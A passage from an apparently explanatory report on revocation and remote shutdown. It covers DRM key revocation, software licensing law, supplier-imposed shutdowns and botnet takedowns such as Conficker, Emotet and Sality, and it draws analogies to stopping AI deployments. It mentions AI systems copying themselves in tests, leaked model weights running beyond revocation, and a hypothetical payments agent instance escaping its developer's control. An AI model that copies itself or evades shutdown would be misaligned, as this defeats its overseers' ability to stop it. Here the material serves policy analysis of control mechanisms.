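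The model also treats all attackers as one opponent whose only aim is to cost the studios money. SlySoft had customers to satisfy, which may be why it used its spare key before the new discs were officially on sale. The best strategy in the model would have been to wait until more of the discs were out.

Readers of the post raised other objections. One noted that no title in the top ten of the DVD sales chart had been there for more than five weeks, and suggested that *L* was only two or three weeks. If *C* and *L* were both three weeks, the studio would keep half. The same reader expected the first break of a hardware player to cost at least a hundred times as much as breaking a PC program. Another reader pointed to tamper-resistant chips that never let a key out, which some people now propose for controlling AI models. Players that are harder to break would raise *C*, but only if AACS LA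 stopped licensing the easily broken ones, because a key from any licensed player opens the same discs.

In the model, AACS LA always revokes a player that attackers have used. One reader doubted that it would dare to revoke Sony's most popular Blu-ray player, since hundreds of thousands of owners would be unable to play new discs. Where each unit has its own keys, AACS LA can revoke only the compromised unit, but an attacker who knows the flaw can buy another unit and extract its keys too.

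Protection can also reduce sales. The Princeton researchers couldn't play their own HD DVDs on their computers because AACS didn't accept the video cards. The model assumes that protection brings in more than it costs, since a rational studio would otherwise sell unprotected discs. Several readers doubted that studios were that rational.

Another objection concerns the case where *C* is zero, meaning that anyone can break the protection at will. Under the formula, the studio then gets nothing. But this was already true of CSS, the older protection on ordinary DVDs, and the studios still seemed to value it. The reader who raised this argued that the model leaves out inconvenience, since most people won't assemble their own tools to play a cracked disc, especially if lawsuits keep the simple tools hard to find. This seems right. The formula describes what determined copiers can do to a film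 better than it predicts a studio's actual losses.

### Streaming: refusal at the next request

A streaming player must request permission and a key from a license server before it can play a film. The player identifies itself with a certificate, and the server can refuse the request. The server is therefore the verifier, and the streaming service or its contractor controls it.

Two widely used systems are Microsoft's PlayReady and Google's Widevine. According to Microsoft's *PlayReady Certificates and Certificate Authority*, Microsoft owns the authority that issues PlayReady certificates and can revoke them. Under the rules in Microsoft's *What is PlayReady Revocation*, companies that run license servers must update their revocation lists once a week and refuse licenses to the devices listed. A revoked player can therefore lose access to both old and new films within about a week. But Microsoft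 lets server operators ignore individual entries, to give companies more control over where their films can go.

Deciding to revoke can take much longer than carrying it out. Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP*, a research company's account of its own work, describes a compromised certificate from a set-top box used with the television service Canal+. Microsoft heard about it in 2022, but the certificate was not revoked until August 12, 2024. The researchers then regained access in less than an hour by using a different identity that the server still accepted. They are not neutral critics, since they had wanted Microsoft to pay for their later findings, but like SlySoft they showed that revoking one credential achieves little if an attacker has another.

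### The PlayReady leak of 2025

In mid-2025 someone using the account Widevineleak published PlayReady certificates on GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns. Some were SL2000, the grade for players that rely mainly on software protection. Others were SL3000, the hardware-based grade meant for the most valuable material, such as 4K films.

According to TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions*, Microsoft responded to the leak by sending GitHub a takedown notice for the SL3000 certificates, and GitHub removed them along with two copies of the collection. The notice didn't cover the SL2000 certificates, which were still online in early August according to Red Hot Cyber's *PlayReady Certificate Leak Forces Microsoft to Step In to Protect Streaming* (2025). In a notice dated December 17, Microsoft (2024) had already asked GitHub to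 remove other collections of SL2000 files. TorrentFreak also reported that Amazon, whose Prime Video service uses PlayReady, indefinitely suspended the accounts of people who had used the leaked certificates.

The takedown removed one public source of the files but didn't affect copies people had already downloaded. Amazon's suspensions applied only to Amazon. To make a leaked certificate useless everywhere, Microsoft has to revoke it and every service has to enforce the revocation.

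Microsoft released a mandatory update to its license-server software on September 4, 2025, and gave operators six months to install it. The date comes from *PlayReady API*, the release notes of the license-server provider Axinom. The *PlayReady-on-Samsung Migration Runbook* (2026), a guide for streaming services by the software company Fora Soft, describes a new revocation list, at a new address, in PlayReady version 4.8 and attributes that version to the leak. That explanation is Fora Soft's, not Microsoft's, and the new list may not include the leaked certificates.

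Revoking leaked certificates could also hurt people who had nothing to do with the leak. Fora Soft compares a television's certificate to a serial number stamped into a lock at the factory, which nobody can change afterwards. Microsoft's list can include the certificate of a whole model or company. If a leaked certificate belongs to a popular television model, refusing it would cut off everyone who bought one.

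### Replacing Widevine modules before revoking them

Google avoids most of this problem in desktop browsers by distributing a replacement first. Chrome and related browsers contain a Widevine component called a content decryption module. When Google finds a security problem, it releases a new module and later revokes all older ones. Axinom's *DRM Announcements*, which passes on Google's notices to streaming services, gives the schedules for four of these replacements.

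| New module in Chrome's stable version | Date for revoking older modules | Time to update |
|---|---|---|
| October 25, 2022 | December 6, 2022 | 42 days |
| August 14, 2024 | October 31, 2024 | 78 days |
| February 4, 2025 | April 30, 2025 | 85 days |
| October 28, 2025 | January 20, 2026 | 84 days |

License servers could refuse the old modules much sooner, but viewers with older browsers would then be unable to watch films. The recent waits are almost as long as the 90 days in the AACS contract, even though Google doesn't need time to press discs. Most browsers update themselves during the wait, so few viewers notice the change. In 2024 the new module didn't support Windows 7 or 8. Services that still had viewers on those systems could override the revocation if they accepted the risk that films would be copied through a module with a known weakness.

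Google revokes individual devices daily. Since 2023, it has revoked whole series of devices once a month, on the fourth Tuesday.

In March 2025 Google also announced that it would end offline licenses in desktop browsers, starting with the Chrome version due that September. An offline license let a viewer play a saved film without contacting the server, so the server could not block playback. The remaining licenses expire when playback ends.

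### What a refused player loses

A revoked disc player can't play discs made after its revocation. A streaming player that is refused new licenses can't play any film that needs one, including a film its owner watched the evening before. Both kinds of revocation prevent future decryption but can't recall a film that someone has already decrypted.

Someone who used AnyDVD in May 2007 could save a film as an ordinary video file. The file has no Media Key Block, needs no license server, and plays on machines that have never had an AACS key. AACS LA could revoke every player's keys without affecting it. Revoking a license likewise wouldn't stop leaked model weights from running.

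AACS LA can sometimes trace such a copy. Discs can contain small variations in the film, and a player's keys determine which variation it decrypts, so the variation in a copy is evidence of which player made it. Several copies from the same source narrow the search. This helps AACS LA choose which player to revoke next, but the copies already in circulation keep working.

The key to a streamed film can also outlast the license that delivered it. Security Explorations obtained a one-month license for a Canal+ film in March 2024 and another in May, and both contained the same key. Licenses for live television channels lasted eight hours, but the channels' keys were the same on April 24 and May 11. The end date restricted only players that enforced it, so anyone who had extracted a film's key could keep using it for as long as the service left the film encrypted with that key. A service can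 re-encrypt its films with new keys, which makes the old ones useless for later downloads, but an old key still opens any encrypted file saved before the change.

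## Commercial software: license terms, activation servers and remote shutdown

Ordinary business software, like the payments agent, usually keeps running after its license ends. A supplier that wants to stop its use can sue or design the program to depend on something only the supplier provides.

### Why running a program needs permission

Copyright restricts copying, so it is not obvious why it should restrict someone who only runs a program they already have. The American answer comes from *MAI v. Peak*, a 1993 case about Peak, a computer repair company. When Peak's technicians worked on a customer's computer, they loaded MAI's software from storage into memory. Under US law, something counts as a copy only if it is stable enough to last for "more than transitory duration". Peak argued that a program in memory fails this test because it disappears when the power goes off.

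The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. According to the legal reference site Digital Law Online, the court noted that Peak's technicians could read the error log and diagnose the fault once the software was loaded, so the copy lasted long enough to count. Congress soon created an exception that reversed the result for cases like Peak's but did not address whether copies in memory count as copies, according to *Content, Sharing, Copyright* on Wendy Seltzer's site.

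If loading a program into memory counts as making a copy, a user makes a new copy each time the program starts and needs permission for it. The owner of a copy has a statutory right to make the copies needed to run it, but a licensee does not. Most software contracts call the customer a licensee, and the Ninth Circuit has accepted that description. *Ninth Circuit's Mixed Opinion in Glider/WoW Bot Case* (2010), on Eric Goldman's blog, concludes that few people can use the owner's right.

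This rule would help the developer of the payments agent against the outside bookkeeper, whom it can't sue for breach of contract. If copyright protects model weights, which is uncertain, he would make an unlicensed copy whenever he started the agent on his server, and the developer could sue him for that.

A lawsuit only works against someone the developer can find. A court can order the bookkeeper to delete the file and fine him if he refuses, but it can't do either to an unknown person who copied the file from his server. Damages are also worth little if the defendant has no money.

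### Conditions and promises

When a customer breaks a term of a license that is still in force, American courts ask whether the term was a condition or a covenant. A condition limits the permission itself, so a customer who breaks it may be copying without permission, which is infringement. A covenant is only a promise, and breaking it is a breach of contract.

Copyright owners prefer to claim infringement. According to *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law*, an account by the law firm Brooks Pierce, this makes it easier to get an injunction (a court order to stop) and may let them recover attorneys' fees and statutory damages, which are sums set by law that don't require proof of a loss.

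These advantages mattered in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), because Jacobsen gave his software away and would have struggled to show lost sales. The software's open-source license, the Artistic License, let anyone copy, modify and distribute it on certain conditions. Katzer copied and modified some of the files. He then distributed the result without describing his changes or including the licensing information, according to Stanford CIS (2008), a center at Stanford's law school. The trial court thought this could only be a breach of contract and refused an injunction.

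The Federal Circuit, another appeals court, set that decision aside. The license stated that its purpose was to set "conditions" for copying, and it granted rights "provided that" the user met them. The legal blog Filewrapper notes that "provided that" signals a condition under California contract law.

The court in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) reached the opposite result. MDY sold Glider, a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft while its owner was away. Blizzard, the game's publisher, banned bots in its terms of use. MDY admitted that its customers were breaking the ban. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011) recounts MDY's argument that the ban was only a covenant. If so, the players had not infringed copyright, and MDY could not be liable for helping them infringe.

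The Ninth Circuit agreed, holding that breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the user exceeds the license in a way that involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. The court was concerned about the effect of its own rule on copies in memory, because a game copies code into memory the whole time someone plays it. If Blizzard could make its permission depend on any behavior it liked, it "could designate any disfavored conduct during software use as copyright infringement" (court's passage quoted in Terekhov, 2010, *MDY v. BLIZZARD*, a mailing list post).

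Blizzard still won on another point. Glider had features to keep the game from detecting and expelling it, and the law firm Reed Smith (2010) reports that the court found these violated the Copyright Act's ban on circumventing technical protection. A supplier may therefore have a stronger case against someone who defeats a technical check than against someone who only breaks the rule it enforces.

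The decision seems unlikely to weaken the GPL, a widely used open-source license that lets people distribute modified versions of a program if they include the source code. Some GPL users worried that it would, and a comment on Princeton CITP's *Ninth Circuit Ruling in MDY v. Blizzard* asked whether a court might now treat the source-code requirement as a mere promise, which would leave the GPL with little force. But the requirement applies to distributing the program, which, unlike playing a game with a bot, is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. If the requirement is a condition, a company that ships a modified version without the source has no permission to ship it, and the copyright owner doesn't have to revoke anything first.

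The developer of the payments agent would need to draft its license with this distinction in mind. If the license limits the agent to three named machines, it restricts copying, so a customer who runs the agent on a fourth would probably infringe the copyright. A ban on payments over $10,000 restricts what the customer does with the agent. Under *MDY*, violating that ban would probably be only a breach of contract, even if the license called it a condition.

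In *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a customer who has bought a perpetual license to a downloaded program may resell it, even if the contract forbids this. The customer must make their own copy unusable at the time of the sale, since continuing to use it would infringe the supplier's right to control reproduction. They also can't split a license for many users and sell the part they don't need.

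The supplier has no easy way to know whether the seller has disabled their copy. The EU Court of Justice said suppliers could use technical measures such as product keys, according to Goodwin's law firm summary, *EU Court of Justice Rules First Sale Doctrine Applies to Software Downloads* (2012). Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Court Rules on the Resale of Used Computer Programs* adds that the court did not discuss how such measures would work. To be useful here, a key would have to stop working on the seller's machine when the buyer started using it, which requires the program to check with an outside party.

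### How programs check for a license

Software suppliers can build in such a check in several ways, which differ mainly in how often the program must contact the supplier. That frequency also determines what the supplier can take back.

| Method | What the program needs | What happens offline | What the supplier can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware key | A small device plugged into the computer | It keeps working | Nothing, unless the customer returns the device |
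| One-time activation | The supplier's approval when the customer installs it | It keeps working once activated | Future installations |
| License server in the customer's office | A free place on a server that limits how many people use the program at once | It works without the internet but not without the office server | The next renewal, if the server's license has an end date |
| Periodic check-in | New approval from the supplier at set intervals | It works until the last approval expires | All use after that date |
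| Constant connection | The supplier's server whenever the program runs | It stops | All use, at once |

Suppose an engineering firm with 60 engineers buys a license that lets 20 of them use a program at once. A license server in the firm's office enforces the limit, so a twenty-first engineer has to wait until someone closes the program. If the firm stops paying, the supplier can't switch the server off remotely and has to wait for the end date in its license file, which might be ten months away. If the server had to check in with the supplier every month, the wait would be a month at most.

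A program that checks in periodically has to stop working when it can't reach the license server. Otherwise, a customer whose license was revoked could keep using it by disconnecting from the network. But this also locks out paying customers who are offline for longer than the check-in interval, such as an engineer who spends six weeks at a site with no internet. Suppliers can allow these customers a longer interval, but revoking their licenses then takes longer.

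All but the last of these checks usually run on the customer's machine as part of the program. A skilled programmer can find and change the instruction that stops the program from starting without approval, and the copy then works for anyone. A constant connection is harder to defeat if the supplier's server does part of the program's work, because removing the check doesn't replace the work done on the server.

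### Revlon and electronic self-help

In 1990 the cosmetics company Revlon was in a dispute with Logisticon, a small Silicon Valley company developing Revlon's warehouse inventory software. The contract set a payment for each stage of the work, and Revlon had stopped paying. One night in October, Logisticon connected to Revlon's computers by telephone, entered its access codes and disabled the software.

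The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990) reports that, according to Revlon's lawsuit, the shutdown closed two of the company's national distribution centers for three days. Revlon, which had $3 billion in annual sales, sent hundreds of workers home. Its supplier, Logisticon, had stopped much of Revlon's distribution with one phone call. Logisticon called the shutdown repossession and argued that, as a small company, it had no other remedies left.

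Lawyers use the term "electronic self-help" for a supplier disabling software to enforce its rights without first going to court. Suppliers have a reasonable case for it. A lawsuit can cost a small supplier more than the unpaid bill, and a large customer can keep using the software until the case ends. A finance company may repossess a car without going to court when the buyer stops paying, and software suppliers saw no reason why they should be treated differently.

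Customers objected that the supplier decides for itself whether there has been a breach. In many disputes, the customer is withholding payment because it thinks the supplier hasn't done the work. The harm can also far exceed the debt. In 1988, the English supplier Rubicon sold United Paints a computer system for £57,264.88, and the two then disagreed about whether the price included moving data from the old system. Pinsent Masons' *Rubicon Computer Systems Limited v United Paints Limited (2000) 2 TCLR 453*, a law firm's case note, reports that someone from Rubicon installed a time lock in the system while £8,748.86, about 15% of the price, was still unpaid. Rubicon activated the lock on June 6, 1989, and United Paints lost the use of the whole system. Two days later, United Paints' lawyers treated the contract as over because of Rubicon's breach.

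Another objection to remote shutdown is that it weakens security. Logisticon could disable Revlon's software only because it had a way into Revlon's computers. Anyone else who obtained the access codes could have used them, and Revlon might not have been able to tell a supplier's shutdown from an attack.

The argument reached its peak over the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law that American states could adopt. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body of lawyers, drafted it in the late 1990s. Early versions allowed a supplier to disable software remotely, without a court order, if it believed the customer had seriously broken the license. SCL's *UCITA*, an article from a British technology law society, describes how software users, who thought the law strongly favored suppliers, lobbied against it. Supporters replied that smaller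 software companies might depend on this kind of self-help to enforce their rights.

In August 2000, UCITA's drafters agreed to cut back its self-help provision, according to *NCCUSL limiting UCITA self-help* (Richards, 2000), a message to a librarians' mailing list. The revised text banned self-help for mass-market software but kept a section on "electronic regulation of performance", which critics thought suppliers could use for the same purpose. Two years later the drafters approved further limits on disabling software on consumers' computers. Each state still had to pass the law separately, and Cox (2002) expected strong opposition and little change in *Free Speech for Software Critics?*.

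Maryland had adopted a version of UCITA in 2000, but the drafters never got the common national rule they wanted. Lawyers also disagreed about the law that UCITA would have replaced. Wiggin and Dana's *E-Commerce UCITA The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* takes the view that a supplier could already use electronic means to enforce a right to repossess. Reed Smith (1999) listed liability for a remote shutdown among the questions the courts had not settled. Given this uncertainty, a supplier that wants the power to shut software down is safest if the contract clearly grants it, and a customer that can't tolerate a shutdown needs to negotiate before signing.

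Customers can ask a court to restore access, but they don't always succeed. In 2018 an English car dealer, Blade Motor Group, was moving to a new software supplier when its old one, Reynolds & Reynolds, remotely locked it out over an alleged debt. Blade used the software to manage its customer records and argued that the lock was irreparably harming its business. Pinsent Masons (2018) reports that the High Court's ruling left Blade without access.

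Advance warning also improves a customer's chance of stopping a revocation or shutdown in court. DigiCert told its customer Alegeus that a revocation was coming, so Alegeus was able to get a restraining order. Logisticon shut down Revlon's software at midnight, so Revlon could only sue afterward.

### Nayara Energy: paid licenses and foreign sanctions

On July 18, 2025, the European Union included Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company partly owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft, in a new set of sanctions against Russia. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara, which runs a refinery that can process 400,000 barrels a day. Nayara had no payment dispute with Microsoft, and neither India nor the United States, where Microsoft is based, had imposed those sanctions.

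Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. In a statement quoted in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that Microsoft was keeping it from "its own data, proprietary tools, and products" despite "fully paid-up licences". It also argued that Microsoft should have given notice and that its business came under Indian jurisdiction.

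The suspension was effective because so much of what Nayara used was on Microsoft's servers. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Nayara's Digital Tool Access After EU Sanctions* reports that the Indian company Rediff supplied replacement email but could not recover the messages and files stored with Microsoft. Revlon lost the use of its warehouse system when Logisticon disabled a program, whereas Nayara lost access to its own correspondence as well as to software. Losing the license for a program on its own disks would not have put that correspondence at risk.

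The refinery cut its output in the same weeks, but probably not because of Microsoft. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions.

On July 28 the judge, Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav, issued a notice formally requiring Microsoft to respond. Microsoft restored Outlook, Teams and its cloud tools on July 30, shortly before the hearing, and Nayara withdrew its case the same day. Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, describes the dispute as resolved. Yadav (2025), in *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services*, adds that the judge left Nayara free to return to court if it had similar problems again.

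The lawsuit may have persuaded Microsoft to restore the services, since it did so within two days of the notice. But the judge never ruled on whether Microsoft had the right to suspend them. A company in Nayara's position still can't be sure that a paid license protects it from a foreign government's sanctions, and has a strong reason to keep copies of its email and files elsewhere.

### The Crew

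The French company Ubisoft released The Crew, a racing game, in December 2014. The game needed a constant connection to Ubisoft's servers, even for someone playing alone. Ubisoft stopped selling it in December 2023 and shut the servers down on March 31, 2024. Marchandon, writing for Reuters, reports that the company began revoking customers' licenses in April, without refunds.

The game had therefore stopped working before Ubisoft revoked any licenses. Players still had their discs, but the program on them could no longer start a race. Revoking the licenses mainly removed the game from players' accounts, so they couldn't download it again.

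Two groups of customers took Ubisoft to court. In the United States, three players brought a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of all buyers), arguing that Ubisoft had told people they could "buy" The Crew when it was selling a license it could revoke. According to Buckley's *Lawsuit against Ubisoft's shutdown of The Crew has an update*, they pointed out that the game's activation code was valid until 2099. Ubisoft replied that customers had bought a limited license. TechBriefly's *Ubisoft defends "The Crew" shutdown, cites limited license* (2025) reports that the company cited a statement on the box that it might cancel access to "one or more specific online features" with 30 days' notice. That wording describes the shutdown poorly, since Ubisoft ended access to the entire game.

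The two sides agreed to settle before the court ruled on the claims. *Ubisoft The Crew Class Action Settlement 2026* (Levine, 2026) gives the terms as $7 in cash or $15 in Ubisoft store credit for each buyer, from a $2 million fund. The game typically cost $40 to $60 at release, so the cash payment is about 12% to 18% of the price. Ubisoft admitted no wrongdoing. The judge gave preliminary approval in April 2026 and scheduled the final hearing for November 13. In France, the consumer association UFC-Que Choisir sued Ubisoft in March 2026. It wants the court to remove contract terms that let publishers shut games down without warning or recourse. It isn't asking Ubisoft to bring the game back, according to PC Gamer's *France's 'leading consumer association,' backed by Stop Killing Games, sues Ubisoft*.

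The Stop Killing Games campaign has asked governments to make publishers leave their games playable when support ends. About 1.3 million people signed its petition to the European Commission. Rodriguez-Amat (2026) explains in *Stop Killing Videogames* that in June 2026 the Commission declined to propose a law and offered to discuss a voluntary code with the industry. A California bill would have required publishers to provide an offline mode or allow community servers, with some exceptions. Holt (2026) reports in *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote* that the bill failed in a state Senate committee that month, although Rodriguez-Amat writes that the committee passed it.

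Steam, a large online game store, now tells customers that a purchase "grants a license". Its competitor GOG responded by advertising its games' offline installers, "which cannot be taken away from you", according to PC Gamer's *Ubisoft's defense against The Crew lawsuit doubles down on a point*. GOG could formally end a customer's license, but someone who has saved the installer can still use it on a computer that never connects to GOG.

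A group of fans eventually made The Crew work without Ubisoft too. They built The Crew Unlimited, a free program that runs on the player's own computer and sends the game the responses that used to come from Ubisoft's servers. Notebookcheck's *The Crew sees a modding team step in with a workaround* gives its release date as September 15, 2025, more than 17 months after the shutdown. It works for people who already have a copy of the game. Ubisoft could try to sue these players, but it would first have to find out who they are, and few would owe enough to cover the cost. The revived game no longer connects to Ubisoft's servers, so Ubisoft can't shut it down again.

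## Botnet takedowns: removing programs that spread by themselves

A botnet is a network of computers that someone has infected with malicious software, or malware, and controls remotely, usually without the computers' owners knowing. Each infected machine, or bot, regularly contacts the operator's servers for instructions, which might be to record passwords, send spam or flood a website with traffic until it fails. Many botnet programs also look for other machines to infect, so the network can grow without further work from the operator.

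Nobody licensed botnet software, so there is no license to revoke. But to remove it, police and security companies have to find the copies, stop them and keep them from coming back, as a developer would if its software were running on machines it didn't control. Some AI systems have copied themselves in tests, and botnet takedowns are the nearest thing to a record of how well such copies can be removed.

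Defenders can seize the command servers, which leaves the bots without commands. They can also take over the domain names that the bots look up and redirect the bots to a server of their own, called a sinkhole. A sinkhole can record the address of each machine that contacts it without sending anything back. If the malware accepts commands from the sinkhole, defenders can make it stop or uninstall itself. Otherwise, someone has to clean or replace the infected machines one at a time.

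### Conficker after its operators left

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just fixed. By January 2009, a third of Windows machines didn't have the fix. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes the contest for control of Conficker's command channel and measures what happened after the defenders won.

Every day, each infected machine generated the same list of 250 random-looking domain names and tried to contact them. The operators knew the formula and needed to register only one name. Defenders worked out the formula too, but had to register or block all 250 names every day. Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group to do this.

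The group mostly succeeded, but it made small errors twice in March 2009. The operators used these errors to reach part of the botnet and install a new version, which generated 50,000 names a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. In April they used it to sell nearly a million people a fake antivirus program for $50 to $100.

After the operators abandoned Conficker, the number of infected machines depended almost entirely on how fast people cleaned them. The researchers used sinkhole records from 62 countries, covering February 2009 to September 2014. They counted the distinct internet addresses seen in each hour and compared the trends. Over longer periods, one machine can look like several, because many providers change a customer's address often (in Germany, typically every 24 hours).

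Conficker kept growing for almost two years after a sinkhole cut it off from its operators, because the copies didn't need orders to infect other machines. In most countries infections peaked around the end of 2010. After that, infections in the median country fell by about 0.9% a week, or 37% a year. At that rate, they would take nearly ten years to fall to 1% of their peak. Six years after the sinkhole began, nearly a million machines were still infected.

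Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centers to speed up cleanup. Germany's identified infected customers, notified them through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a call center. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with such centers cleaned up faster than others. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands told the researchers that the providers had received the Conficker data. The providers may have ignored it because a botnet without an operator seemed harmless. That was probably a mistake, since about 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records.

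The study also found that unlicensed software helped explain why some countries had more Conficker infections than others. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy, although Microsoft says it sends them security updates too. Automatic updates also deliver Microsoft's malware removal tool, so fear of remote license enforcement seems to have kept some machines from getting the program that would have cleaned them.

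### Stop commands for Coreflood and Emotet

The Coreflood program recorded what people typed, including their passwords, and had infected more than 2 million computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. On April 12, 2011, the US government seized five of its command servers and replaced them with two substitutes. When infected computers requested orders, the substitutes responded with a command for Coreflood to stop running, according to a court filing by the U.S. government (2011). A federal court in Connecticut had authorized this in a temporary restraining order. eWeek's *FBI Shuts Down Coreflood Botnet, Zombies Transmitting Financial Data* reports that a senior FBI official called these actions the first of their kind in the United States.

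The command worked because Coreflood was old. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) notes that Coreflood accepted commands from any server it reached at the right address, whereas many newer botnets check that commands come from their operators.

The command stopped Coreflood only for the current session, so the substitute server had to repeat it whenever the program started again (WeLiveSecurity, 2011). The command also left the malware installed. *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI* reports that Microsoft took the unusual step of releasing a second version of its monthly cleaning tool to attack the botnet again. The court then issued a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order, so that the substitute server could keep answering. The government told the court that the operation had greatly reduced the botnet's size.

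Ten years later, police stopped a botnet and also removed its software. Emotet had infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Criminals used it mainly to deliver other malware, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's infrastructure (Eurojust, *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021).

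Emotet regularly downloaded updates of itself. Police outside the United States replaced the malware on servers in their own jurisdictions with a file they had written, and infected computers downloaded it as a routine update. The file stopped the operators from communicating with those computers. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* describes the final step, in which a German police file made each copy uninstall itself at 1 p.m. on April 25 by the computer's own clock. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* reported that roughly one million computers were affected.

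The police had in effect given Emotet an expiry date. Once a computer had the file, it needed no further command to remove Emotet, so the operators had none to block. But a computer that never fetched the file kept its copy of Emotet. The uninstall also didn't protect computers from new infection attempts by anyone who still had the code.

A software developer could build a similar command channel into its own product. If the payments agent regularly checked for instructions from its developer and accepted only signed ones, the developer could order all three instances to stop, including the one on the bookkeeper's server. The bookkeeper could still disconnect the server or remove the code that checks for instructions. The developer's signing key would also be valuable to thieves, who could use it to send orders to every firm's payments agent, just as whoever controlled Coreflood's servers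 could control Coreflood.

### Changing computers without the owners' consent

In the Coreflood operation, criminal warrants allowed the government to seize servers and domain names. The warrants didn't settle whether it could send commands to the victims' computers, so it also filed a civil complaint against the operators and asked for the restraining order. Microsoft supplied technical information based on its recent takedowns of two other botnets, Rustock and Waledac.

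The owners of the infected computers took no part in this, and eWeek reported that the government didn't need their permission to send the stop command. They had done nothing wrong, and most didn't know about the court case in which they might have objected. A command that is harmless on a test machine could crash an unusual one, perhaps in a hospital or a factory. A government that can send a command to a private computer might also be able to read what is on it.

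Defenders reply that the owner has already lost control of the computer to a criminal, who is using it to rob the owner and attack other people, and that sending the malware a stop command takes away nothing the owner wanted. The government also accepted limits in the Coreflood case. According to WeLiveSecurity, it promised not to store or review anything the infected computers sent except their network address, port and time of contact, and it planned to send commands only to computers in the United States.

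Conficker gives this reply some support, because national centers tried the obvious alternative of notifying owners and letting them decide, with no visible effect. Importantly, a judge had to approve the commands in the Coreflood case before they were sent, whereas Logisticon disabled Revlon's software on its own judgment.

The argument is most convincing for a stop command, which doesn't change the owner's files and has only a temporary effect. Uninstalling software changes the machine permanently, so an error would be harder to undo. The Emotet takedown also raised a question of jurisdiction, because police in one country placed a file on a server there for computers in other countries to download. No single court had authority over all the machines. A judge who approves such an operation can't consent for owners abroad, and those owners may have no practical way to complain if it goes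 wrong.

Seizing servers abroad is simpler legally but requires more cooperation. A host in Bulgaria doesn't have to obey an American warrant, so each country's police must act on their own territory. In an August 2026 takedown, US agencies seized domains in the United States while authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Kapko's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (2026) reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, dated the start of the work behind that operation to 2017.

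### Botnets without a central server

That botnet was Sality, which had been running since 2003. It lasted so long partly because it was peer-to-peer, meaning infected machines passed orders to each other, so police had no central server to seize.

Each Sality bot kept a list of super peers, which were other infected machines it could reach directly. Every 40 minutes it checked whether they were online, and it gradually dropped those that didn't answer. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the security company, which ran the technical side of the takedown, used this behavior to defeat the botnet. Any publicly reachable machine that followed the protocol could join the network, so CrowdStrike joined it, caused bots to discard the real super peers from their lists, and filled the empty places with its own sinkholes.

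CrowdStrike started with the super peers, which carried most of the communication. Most of the other bots were behind firewalls or home routers, so CrowdStrike couldn't contact them directly. It waited for them to contact a sinkhole during their regular checks and then emptied their lists. Police took down the web addresses from which the bots downloaded other malware. The operator lost access to more than 15,000 machines.

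Sality's operator couldn't easily have prevented this by releasing a safer version. Sality spread by attaching itself to other programs on a disk, so a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. CrowdStrike argues that every weakness in the protocol was therefore permanent.

But CrowdStrike didn't remove Sality from infected machines. Sality's designers had left the peer list unprotected but required a valid signature on the programs that bots downloaded. Without the operator's signing key, defenders probably couldn't have delivered an uninstaller as the police did with Emotet. Malware that Sality had already installed stayed active, and CrowdStrike advised owners to remove it. Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks infected machines, began working with internet providers to notify the owners, a method that had done little against Conficker.

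Copies are also hard to count, as reports on Sality show. Kapko writes that it had infected more than 11 million devices. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) gives Europol's figures as 11 million internet addresses over the botnet's lifetime and at most a million machines at its peak. One machine can use many addresses, so the two totals can differ widely.

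Some botnets have several command channels, and defenders have to cut them all at about the same time. GameOver Zeus, which CrowdStrike helped disrupt in 2014, had a peer-to-peer network and, like Conficker, a formula for generating backup domain names. The defenders simultaneously spread a false peer list, took over the backup names and disrupted the operator's servers. If they had left one channel open for even a few hours, the operator could have used it to regain control.

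### What operators do after a takedown

After a takedown, the operator is usually still free, still has the source code, and has a clear idea of what went wrong. Kaspersky and Microsoft took over the Kelihos botnet in September 2011, when it had an estimated 40,000 infected computers. According to Sophos, a new version with a slightly modified protocol was large enough by March 2012 to need a second takeover. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* describes the arrest of its main operator, Pyotr Levashov, in a later operation. He had run the Storm and Waledac botnets before Kelihos.

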